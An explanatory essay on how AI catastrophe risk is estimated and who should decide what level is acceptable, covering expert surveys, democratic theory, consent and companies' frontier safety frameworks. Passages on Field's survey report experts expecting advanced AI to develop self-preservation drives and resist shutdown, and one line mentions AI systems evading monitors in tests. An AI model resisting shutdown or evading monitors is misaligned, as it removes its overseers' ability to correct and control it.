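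An estimate of a model's risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic this decade is 5% with the AI models already available and 5.1% if one company releases another. The company can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points, but the public would still face a 5.1% risk. If ten companies each add the same amount, the total rises by a full percentage point, although no single release looks important. And if two rivals are about to release equally capable models, each can say that its own adds almost nothing, because the other will be available anyway.

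The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk that model adds, while a government deciding whether to let the whole industry continue needs to know the total risk. If the government were told only the added risk, its decision would leave out most of the danger.

Analysts have to choose how to treat unknown routes to harm. An analyst who identifies three routes with a probability of about 1% each can report a total of about 3%, but this assumes that routes nobody has thought of have a probability of zero. Adding an allowance as large as the known total would double the estimate, and no data can show whether that is too much or too little.

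The risk from known routes is also harder to estimate when failures are connected. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same flaw disables both. Touzet and colleagues say that published AI estimates tend to neglect such connections. They also find that most published work covers one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, or measures only what a model can do. A model's score on a hacking test is one input to a risk estimate, which also has to include who might use the model, against what targets and with what result.

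### The Delphi study

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a recent study with unusually high figures, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

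If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the dangers, the estimate for that risk fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 had a probability of at least 5%. The study did not specify which efforts, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

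Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did more than $100 billion of damage, so it would have counted as a catastrophe under the financial threshold. This helps explain why environmental harm and unemployment were both among the five risks that stayed above 10%.

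Putting those losses on the same level also implies an exchange rate. Taken literally, $100 billion for a million deaths is $100,000 per life, less than half of what Jones assumes Americans pay for one extra year of life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. They first set the financial limit at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, partly because some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year and so would have counted as catastrophic before the study began.

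They conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be unacceptable under most systems for governing risk. That may be true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it is much less obvious for a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the probability comes from each outcome.

### Definition or belief?

Some other estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are much lower, and some are much higher. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%. They also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

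In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Some individual experts are even further apart. According to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

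| Estimate | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Five years | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments | 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| AI researchers, reported by Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | 0–70%, median 5% |
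| Individual experts, reported by Field | Existential catastrophe | Varies or unstated | Near 0% to 99% |

The Delphi figure of 21.5% is about 60 to 2,000 times higher than the tournament figures for roughly the same period. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, since the tournaments required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial losses. Some of it comes from who answered. Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) have differed by about a factor of ten on AI risk. If the same difference applies here, the definition and other features of the studies would have to explain the remaining factor of 6 to 200. Nobody put both questions to the same people, so the gap can't be divided more exactly.

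Another apparent conflict arises because the estimates cover different periods. A 3% chance of extinction this century looks much higher than a 0.35% chance by 2030, but spread evenly, it is about 0.2% every five years, which is within the tournaments' range.

The estimate also depends on how researchers combine answers. The median of the survey's 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Someone with a break-even risk of 10% would go ahead based on the median but refuse based on the mean. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a minority of alarmed experts can also pull upwards.

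None of this can explain why researchers gave answers from 0% to 70% to the same question. Some may have understood "disempowerment" differently or had different dates in mind, but a gap that large must come mostly from disagreement about what AI will do.

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI an average of 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics.

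The people least worried about AI were the least familiar with the ideas of safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Learning about such theories might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them. Only 10% of the experts Field contacted replied. About ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, so the averages for that group are rough.

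Whether operators could switch off an advanced system is a factual question, though a hard one. Other items in the survey combined fact and value. Someone can disagree that advanced AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" because they expect it soon, or because they think even a distant catastrophe deserves attention now.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the survey's question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so the similarity between them adds little evidence. A minister who asked several chatbots might wrongly conclude that the experts had reached a consensus.

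### What the public can claim

If an estimate includes a choice about what counts as a catastrophe, or about which error to avoid, the people who live with the consequences have reason to want a say in that choice. Residents of Chester, who did not dispute the chemistry, had this kind of claim when they asked officials to study all of the city's pollution together.

Inductive risk shows that someone's values affect the estimate, but not whose values should. Douglas concludes that scientists, like anyone else, must consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors. That conclusion is compatible with leaving the whole matter to conscientious scientists. The case for the public also requires the premise that scientists have no special authority over these values.

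Weinberg accepted that premise for questions that science cannot answer, and thought public debate had helped make American reactors safer. American designs had containment shells when Soviet ones did not. But he also thought that unlikely accidents began to sound plausible once people discussed them often enough, and that political pressure could force a decision on emergency cooling systems before engineers had finished testing them. He wanted scientists to settle what they could and to say clearly where their knowledge ended.

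An estimate that involves value judgments can still be wrong. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, whatever their values, because the longer period includes the shorter one. A forecaster whose "90% likely" events happen half the time is overconfident. People can't check forecasts of extinction this way, but they can check forecasts of the steps that might lead to it, such as whether AI systems will evade their monitors in tests next year.

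A public panel could reasonably decide that a permanent dictatorship should count as a catastrophe, but it could not establish by vote that AI makes one unlikely.

### Three proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for researchers to state their assumptions, though they can state only the ones they have noticed. Rudner recommended something like this, arguing that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments they make. It works best when readers can recalculate the result using their own assumptions. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so readers can look at the probabilities for lower levels of harm. But their experts gave a single probability for the whole catastrophic level, so readers cannot separate the probability of a million deaths from that of a $100 billion loss. The study would have had to ask about each one separately.

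Giving a range instead of a single figure shows how uncertain an estimate is and can show whether the uncertainty matters. If an expert's range runs from 1% to 20%, it leaves the decision open for someone whose break-even risk is 10%, but not for someone whose break-even risk is 30%. Someone still has to choose the confidence level, since a 99% interval is wider than a 90% one. People can also quote whichever end of the range suits them, so a company may cite the bottom and a campaigner the top. Always acting on the worst figure resembles a rule that Jeffrey criticized as extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that nature is against us.

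The survey's range of 0% to 70% covers different researchers' estimates, rather than the values a typical researcher finds plausible. Some researchers are nearly certain that there is no danger, and others think catastrophe is more likely than not.

Agreeing on definitions beforehand deals more directly with the value judgments. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the planning stage determines which impacts get attention, whom organisations consult and how much risk they will accept. Settling these matters before the results arrive prevents anyone from redefining catastrophe to avoid an awkward figure.

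Levy and Perl (2026) propose a procedure of this kind in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and describes the conditions in which the AI system will operate. Engineers then test the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The procedure suits their example, a car's automatic braking system, because everyone can recognise a failure and engineers can produce thousands of test cases. It leaves out deliberate attacks, and no comparable set of test cases exists for human extinction. Because an authority takes the first step, the procedure would also need an extra stage to involve the public.

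That stage can be simple. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale of harms on six experts and adjusted its limits in response. A panel of ordinary citizens could have considered the same scale and said whether a $100 billion loss belongs in the same category as a million deaths, or whether five years is long enough to look ahead. If the panel could not agree, the researchers could report a separate probability for each definition. They would need to revise the definitions occasionally as people discovered new dangers, and keep the old figures alongside the new so that readers did not mistake a change of wording for a change in risk.

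Better definitions would make studies easier to compare but would do little to narrow the range from 0% to 70%, because those researchers had already answered the same question. An official acting on their answers would still have to decide whose reasons were more convincing, or how to act without knowing.

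## Why the choice might belong to the public, and the objections

Even if experts have no special authority to accept a risk of catastrophe, a further argument is needed to show that the public does. Perhaps nobody may run such a risk, or perhaps the choice belongs only to the people with the most to lose. The available arguments for public choice also favour different people. Arguments about political authority usually support a decision by a majority of one country's voters, while arguments about consent can protect a single person who refuses, in any country.

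### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best should therefore have authority over others. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the answers than others. Even so, his reply to the person who knows best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs must still get the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government's authority, so that authority must come from somewhere else, and Estlund thinks expertise cannot supply it.

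Estlund's reason is that people can honestly doubt who the experts are. If one religion were true and its priests knew what the law should be, a rule that knowledge gives authority would put the priests in charge of everyone who failed to recognise this. He therefore requires a justification for political power that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He ignores objections from the crazy and the vicious, such as people who think their own race should rule the others, but counts objections from many people who are simply mistaken.

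Democracy has to pass the same test, and Estlund doesn't think its fairness is enough. A coin flip would also treat everyone equally, since no one could change the result. He instead compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because the jury got it wrong, since properly run trials reach the right answer more often than chance would. Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people for a similar reason, provided voters make some effort to reach good ones.

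The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people about too. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he argued that a panel of economists who stopped voters from imposing a tariff would be protecting consumers from the voters. He thought it more arrogant to rule people without knowing better than to rule them because one knows better. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority is also a boss, but said that "because I know best" doesn't justify being one. Caplan thought it was still a better reason than "because there are more of us", and in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he said Estlund's test came close to being a circular defence of democracy.

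Numbers alone do seem a weak reason. Estlund's answer depends on the quality of the procedure. It supports a public decision only if there has been enough discussion to make the result better than a guess, so it gives little support to a snap referendum on AI among people who have heard none of the arguments.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato wanted people of exceptional knowledge and virtue to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) called this guardianship in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He tested the idea on nuclear strategy, which he took to be its best case because few subjects were as technical and none affected more people.

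Dahl replied that the central questions are moral, such as whether a country may threaten a nuclear war that it would be wrong to fight, or what purpose it would serve to destroy Soviet cities if Soviet missiles were already on their way. He argued that officials who understood missiles had no special skill at answering such questions, and he suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

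He gave an example of a choice that expertise alone can't settle. One strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, almost every American dies. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of Americans. Suppose the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second. The expected toll is then about 5% of the population either way. Someone who knew both probabilities exactly would still have to decide whether a better chance of peace is worth the risk of losing almost everyone.

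Dahl also doubted the experts' practical judgment. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both happened, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the centre that was supposed to warn of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

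Even wise guardians might not use their power for the public's benefit. Dahl pointed out that voters can take back authority they have delegated, but a people that has given its authority away to guardians can recover it only by revolution.

One of Dahl's arguments applies poorly to extinction. He thought that people who govern themselves will make mistakes, learn from them and become more responsible. But no one can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, which is also a problem for Starr's trust in trial and error. Because this is equally true of guardians, it doesn't strengthen the case for them, but it does remove one of the advantages Dahl claimed for the public.

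### Citizens choose the aims

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) proposes a way to give the public control without expecting everyone to become an expert. Citizens choose society's aims and how much of one to give up for another, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. For AI, voters might decide that ending most diseases would justify at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, and experts would judge whether any plan met that limit. This resembles the Red Book's division of labour, with voters in the place of agency heads.

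Christiano accepts that some people are better than others at thinking about aims, but says that a society with many different outlooks has no uncontroversial way to identify them. He also admits that the scheme is incomplete, because citizens need some confidence that officials are pursuing the aims the citizens chose.

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that voters struggle to judge how well a party has served their goals. A yacht owner can leave the sailing to the captain because the owner can at least see whether they have reached Bermuda. But if voters elect a party to cut unemployment and it doubles, the party may have failed, or every other policy might have made things even worse, and voters don't know enough economics to tell which.

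When the risk is extinction, survival is weak evidence that officials kept the risk low. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that officials kept the risk to the limit of 1 in 10,000 and that they let it reach 5%. If the AI is launched and everyone survives, the citizen should still think there is about a 49% chance that the officials broke the limit, because survival was very likely in both cases. Voters could enforce the limit only by checking the officials' work before the launch, or by trusting someone else to check it.

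Christiano replies that people rely on other people's knowledge all the time. Few patients understand their medicine, but they can use it well with a doctor's guidance. He argues that voters can also choose well if they have equally reliable guidance on politics. He adds that after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, Black people in the American South soon regained much of the school funding that they had lost along with the vote. This is good evidence that people without much political knowledge can use a vote to serve their own interests. But parents can see whether a school has improved, whereas an AI system might give no sign of danger until it was too late.

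### Rule by the competent

Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that incompetent citizens should not be allowed to vote. He compares them to a jury that ignores the evidence, reasons from conspiracy theories or convicts a man for his religion. He thinks nobody should enforce such a jury's verdict, even if it happens to be correct, because careless jurors expose a defendant to an undue risk of serious harm. Bad voting can also deprive people of their money, freedom or lives, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury. A country might, for instance, require voters to pass an exam in basic social science. He notes that every democracy already excludes children as incompetent.

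A choice about AI catastrophe fits this reasoning better than most elections do, since the stakes are extremely high and nobody can opt out. But to avoid the fallacy Estlund identified, Brennan claims only that the incompetent should not rule. This leaves open who should, so it doesn't follow that AI experts should make the choice. He also requires decision-makers to be morally reasonable, so a brilliant engineer who cared little about other people's deaths would be as unfit as an ignorant voter.

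Estlund objects to selecting voters by exam because the people who do well may share a hidden bias that outweighs their extra knowledge. Ingham and Wiens extend this objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group. ("Epistocracy" means rule by the knowledgeable.) This seems plausible for AI. An exam in machine learning would favour people who build AI for a living, some of whom own shares in AI companies. An exam in the theories of AI safety would favour people who are more worried than average, judging by Field's survey. Either group might know more than the public and still give a biased answer.

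Brennan concedes that reasonable people could reject any such exam, and that restricted voting is therefore unjust to some extent, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts that voters need more competence when more is at stake, but defends universal suffrage because excluding people cannot guarantee a competent decision.

Brennan's own jury analogy suggests a milder remedy. American courts draw potential jurors at random, dismiss some who are plainly biased and have the rest hear the evidence. A citizens' panel on AI could work the same way without taking away anyone's vote.

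### Are there experts on values?

A defender of **technocracy**, or rule by those with the relevant expertise, might argue that people who study values should decide instead of engineers. Ethicists know the common mistakes in moral argument, and economists know how to make trade-offs consistent. Brennan argues on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that ordinary citizens may be no better at judging values than facts, because the same biases affect both. He adds that many students in introductory political philosophy classes can't grasp the basic issues even when their grades depend on it.

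People probably differ in how well they reason about values, but specialists disagree about the questions that matter most for AI. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a year of life is worth about 70 times as much, relative to consumption, as in Jones's, and philosophers have not settled how much future people count. Nobody has a record of being right about future generations that compares to a weather forecaster's years of accurate forecasts. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that expertise on complex political questions is often not robust enough to justify authority. According to *Authority and Expertise*, citizens with different outlooks usually have reason to follow different experts, or none.

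Training may also help less than hoped. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option, but most preferred the gamble when the experimenters described the same programmes in different words. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

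Ethicists can still be useful, for example by showing people what their own views imply. If an ethicist's argument is good, others can follow it and change their minds without the ethicist needing any power over them.

### Delegation to a committee

Democracies already leave some value judgments to officials. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and high employment, but the Fed itself chose 2% as its inflation target. Perhaps voters can likewise let a committee set the acceptable chance of catastrophe, much as Americans left reactor safety goals to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A small body that doesn't have to win elections may also think more carefully. Pettit (2004) observes in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that the ideals of careful deliberation and popular control often conflict.

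This is a good objection to holding a referendum on every risk, but it doesn't show that the public lacks authority. Only someone who has authority can delegate it, and Congress can change the Federal Reserve's goals or abolish the institution. A company that imposes a risk without a legal mandate cannot claim that voters delegated the choice to it.

People must also be able to take back authority before a catastrophe happens. If a central bank lets inflation rise, everyone notices, and the bank can correct its policy. Nobody could hold a committee to account after human extinction. A legislature that delegated this choice would therefore need to approve the risk limit beforehand and keep the power to stop a project before it became dangerous. That would leave the committee much less freedom than a central bank has.

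### Imposing a risk without consent

Firing a revolver with one bullet in a thousand chambers at a sleeping stranger is wrong, even if the gun only clicks and the stranger never finds out. It is wrong partly because the stranger had no say. This kind of objection doesn't depend on whether the public makes good decisions, because people who make bad decisions still have a right not to be targets.

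Requiring actual consent would, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. Because almost everything people do puts others at some risk, a driver would need permission from every pedestrian along the route, and an airline from everyone under the flight path. Hypothetical consent avoids this by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions, but somebody has to choose those conditions.

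The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, tries to keep the moral force of consent without giving each person a veto. He gives everyone a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. Under standard risk analysis, as in cost-benefit analysis, a factory's benefits to Sweden as a whole can outweigh the illness it causes next door. Hansson finds this strange because mainstream economists don't accept taking money from a rich person without consent just because a poor person would gain, yet risk analysis lets the rich person endanger the poor one because the rich person would gain. He would require whoever imposes a risk on a particular person, Ms Smith, to justify exposing her, not merely to show that the total benefits are larger.

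Except in unusual cases, only Ms Smith's own interest can override her right. In later work, Hansson added that the risk should be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. Drivers endanger one another and the people around them, but almost everyone benefits from roads, including people who never drive.

AI would meet Hansson's condition only if the benefits reached the people in danger. A farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in California would face the same chance of extinction, but the shareholder might become very rich while the farmer gained little. Making the AI safer would reduce the risk to both, but the gains would still have to be shared to make the arrangement fairer. On Hansson's view, then, whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on who gets the money and the medicine.

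### Fischhoff's alternative to a veto

Fischhoff's standard requires everyone to gain on balance, but he did not give each person a veto either, because people who knew that a project depended on their agreement could demand nearly all of its profits. He compared this to building a road, where the government can take the land it needs if it pays the owner, usually at the market price. The owner cannot hold out for more, but should not end up worse off. In the same way, people would have to accept a risk if they received benefits they would ordinarily consider enough.

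To find out how much is enough, Fischhoff proposed panels of randomly chosen citizens, who would get help and time to work out what they think. The panels would set general rules for which risks are too small to require any benefit and what benefits make up for larger ones. Scientists would then apply the rules to each technology. An agency could adjust the results for fairness, for example by demanding extra compensation for people in poor areas, who often settle for less.

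The rules would have to satisfy only people with "reasonable" values. Fischhoff would leave out those who enjoy danger and those who would do almost anything to avoid it, such as someone who risks malnutrition to keep traces of pesticide out of their food. This seems workable for a landfill, but for AI, the definition of "reasonable" could determine whether the risk counts as acceptable. Leaving out the most cautious 5% of humanity would mean ignoring 400 million people, many of whom might reasonably be content with the world as it is.

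Compensation for a risk of extinction would also be enormous. Jones uses a value of $250,000 for a year of an American's life. At that value, a person with 40 years left would need about $500,000 in benefits to make up for a 5% chance of death. That comes to about $170 trillion for the whole United States, more than five times what its economy produces in a year. A successful AI might be worth that much, but nobody would be alive to receive compensation after an extinction, unlike after an accident at a landfill.

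### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone?

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 55 would accept up to a 10% chance of extinction for the benefits AI might bring, 30 would accept at most 1%, and 15 at most 0.1%. A simple majority would allow a risk of 10%, a two-thirds rule would allow only 1%, and a nine-tenths rule would allow only 0.1%. Whoever writes the voting rule can therefore change the acceptable risk by a factor of 100, even though the voters' values stay the same.

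There is a case for letting the majority decide. Estlund argues that a one-person veto would favour the status quo whether or not it was more just than the alternative. If 15 of 100 people can block a project, they in effect decide for the other 85. Democracies also already expose unwilling minorities to the risk of death when they conscript soldiers.

But governments usually defend conscription as a response to an enemy who would kill or conquer people if nobody fought. That defense applies to an AI project only if not building it is also very dangerous. People who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it, which they could not do after an extinction. Estlund's example of a law that is unjust but still binding is a tax that leaves the taxpayer able to live decently. He says democratic authority has limits and does not try to specify them, but a gamble with everyone's life is a natural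 place to set one.

Estlund also thinks a refusal to consent can have no effect when the refusal is wrong. A person who rejected a decent system of courts would still be bound by its verdicts, because everyone has a duty to support such a system. But it is much harder to see why someone would be wrong to refuse a 5% chance that their children will die. A duty to accept democratic government doesn't require people to accept every gamble voters choose.

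So the case for requiring much more than a simple majority looks strong, at least when the benefits can wait.

### Who counts as the public?

Like the feared ignition of the atmosphere, an AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere, so an American vote on AI would leave out about 96% of those at risk. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people all over the world.

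Estlund's account of authority doesn't explain why an American election could commit people in Kenya to a risk of extinction. He thinks people must obey the courts where they live because dividing the world into districts is a sensible way to provide justice for everyone. That may explain why an American court can bind someone in Ohio.

No institution can hold a vote of everyone on Earth. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu has about 10,000, but each gets one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Governments could agree on a limit by treaty, but many of them do not allow free elections, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what their citizens accept. A treaty would still include far more of the people at risk than one country's decision.

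Children make up nearly a third of the people alive, and they have the most years to lose. As Brennan says, democracies exclude them for lack of competence, but that does not make their interests count for less. Fischhoff contrasts a worker who chooses to live beside a factory for the cheap housing and short commute with a child who faces the same risk without choosing it, because the child's parents could not afford to move away. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, but an older parent with an illness that AI might cure could have different interests from a healthy ten-year-old.

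Future people cannot vote or consent. Fischhoff suggests including them either by counting present people's concern for their descendants or by directly calculating the consequences for future individuals. He expected both costs and benefits to become vanishingly small in the distant future in many cases. That may be true of a landfill, but extinction would affect every later generation as much as it affected the next one.

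Consent is hard to apply to future generations. If AI killed everyone, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so none of them could complain that they weren't asked. If AI succeeded, later generations would probably be glad that someone took the chance. If only actual complaints count, then future people provide no reason to reject the gamble, however bad the odds. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations matters needs a different reason, such as the value of the lives those people would have had, and present voters would have to weigh it on their behalf.

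### When refusing costs lives

About 60 million people die every year. If a successful AI would halve that number, a ten-year delay would mean about 300 million deaths that the AI could have prevented. Going ahead at once with a 5% chance of extinction would cause 400 million deaths in expectation, counting only people alive now. With a 3% chance, the figure is 240 million, and the delay looks worse. This comparison assumes that waiting would remove the danger completely, that the medical benefits would come immediately and that every death counts the same.

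People who die during a delay have not consented to it either. A rule that requires consent from everyone an option might harm would forbid both going ahead and waiting, so it cannot guide the decision.

One reply is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Hansson's right protects people against risks from other people's actions, and a disease is not an action. But a ban on AI is an action, because it stops willing people from developing treatments that patients want. Those patients would have a strong case if they were risking only their own lives, as someone who takes an experimental drug does. With AI, they would also be risking everyone else's lives, including those of people who object.

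People who refuse the risk therefore seem to have the stronger claim, but it has limits. If AI could cure cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths from extinction would be about eight. It would be hard to defend a minority's right to block the cure in that case. If the risk were 5%, overriding the minority would be hard to justify, particularly if a slower route could bring most of the same benefits. Between those cases, the answer depends on how much worse it is to kill than to let die, which the right to refuse does not settle.

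### Values without the mistakes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors. He worried that people focus on vivid dangers and ignore how unlikely they are. If voters demand protection from a chemical because they think it is 1,000 times deadlier than it is, officials should correct the mistake instead of acting on it. But officials should take voters seriously when they demand extra protection from cancer because they consider it a worse way to die than a car crash.

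Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that facts and values are hard to separate, because people's values shape what they believe about the facts. People who admire business and dislike regulation tend to doubt that pollution is dangerous, while people who distrust business and care about equality tend to believe it is. An official who corrects either group may therefore be taking sides in a dispute about how people should live. Sunstein answered that forming beliefs this way is a kind of faulty reasoning. Both sides have a point, since a belief can express a person's values and still be false, and a policy based on it can still cause deaths.

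Members of the public who rate a risk higher than experts do may not be making a mistake. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, but a listener thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their whole analysis is wrong, in which case the probability would be 10%. The listener should then put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the experts' figure, even after understanding everything they said.

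When people argue about risk, their real complaint may be about how they are treated. Fischhoff thought some people feel they are losing rights and respect, but have to argue about probabilities because officials will not discuss anything else. More accurate information about the danger would not answer that complaint.

Officials could ask people what they would accept at several levels of risk, such as one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The answers would show something about people's values before anyone had agreed on an estimate of the risk. But respondents would have to take each figure as given, and someone who distrusts the people asking may not do that.

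## Who sets the acceptable level for AI now

No legislature or regulator has said how large a chance of AI catastrophe is acceptable. Companies still have to decide whether to train and release larger models, and they accept the risk whenever they go ahead. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% higher chance that someone will use the model's instructions to obtain a biological weapon. The company may never have written down or even estimated that figure.

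### The risk behind a capability threshold

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. These policies rarely mention probabilities and instead rely on **capability thresholds**, which are limits defined by what an AI system can do, such as giving a novice real help with making a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or stop.

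A capability threshold implies an accepted risk even if nobody has calculated it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model just below the threshold raises that chance to 1.5 in 10,000. Over 20 attempts, a company that releases the model adds about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If an attack would kill a million people, the company has accepted 1,000 expected deaths a year.

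The implied risk can change while the threshold stays the same. If 200 people a year start trying, the same release adds 10,000 expected deaths. To notice this, a company would have to track potential attackers as well as its own models, and few promise to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI developers manage risk. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring such outside changes.

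Koessler and colleagues would start from the risk instead. A company or regulator would first state a probability and severity of harm that it will not exceed. Analysts would then trace how a model could cause that harm and work out how capable it would have to be to exceed the limit. That level would become the threshold. Day-to-day decisions would still rest mainly on capabilities, because developers can test what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster.

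When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if very few people could exploit the capability. It can also lead a company to unintentionally allow very different levels of risk in its limits on hacking and on weapons design.

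OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks specify a severity of harm but not the probability of it that each company would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for the danger of a model pursuing its own goals, because it regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory. All twelve companies scored zero for expressing their risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

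### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks" (those that remain after safeguards). This is unusually plain wording about who accepts risk. The table shows how five companies divided the work in the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated.

| Company | Who decides | Who else has a role |
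|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | A safety group advises, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate oversight trust receive the safety reports |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Internal auditors |
| Naver | The board or its risk committee | An internal AI centre advises |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not specified |

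The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, and most of the other companies describe no similar power. But everyone named in the table works for the company or serves on a body within its governance structure, and none of them represents the people outside it who would share the risk.

Companies can also rewrite their limits. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils and described one threshold as roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The third version removed the councils' names and the figure. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for these changes. They caution that a company can simplify its public policy while tightening its practice, but outsiders can't tell whether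 it has done so. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, invited comments on its limits and published all the comments.

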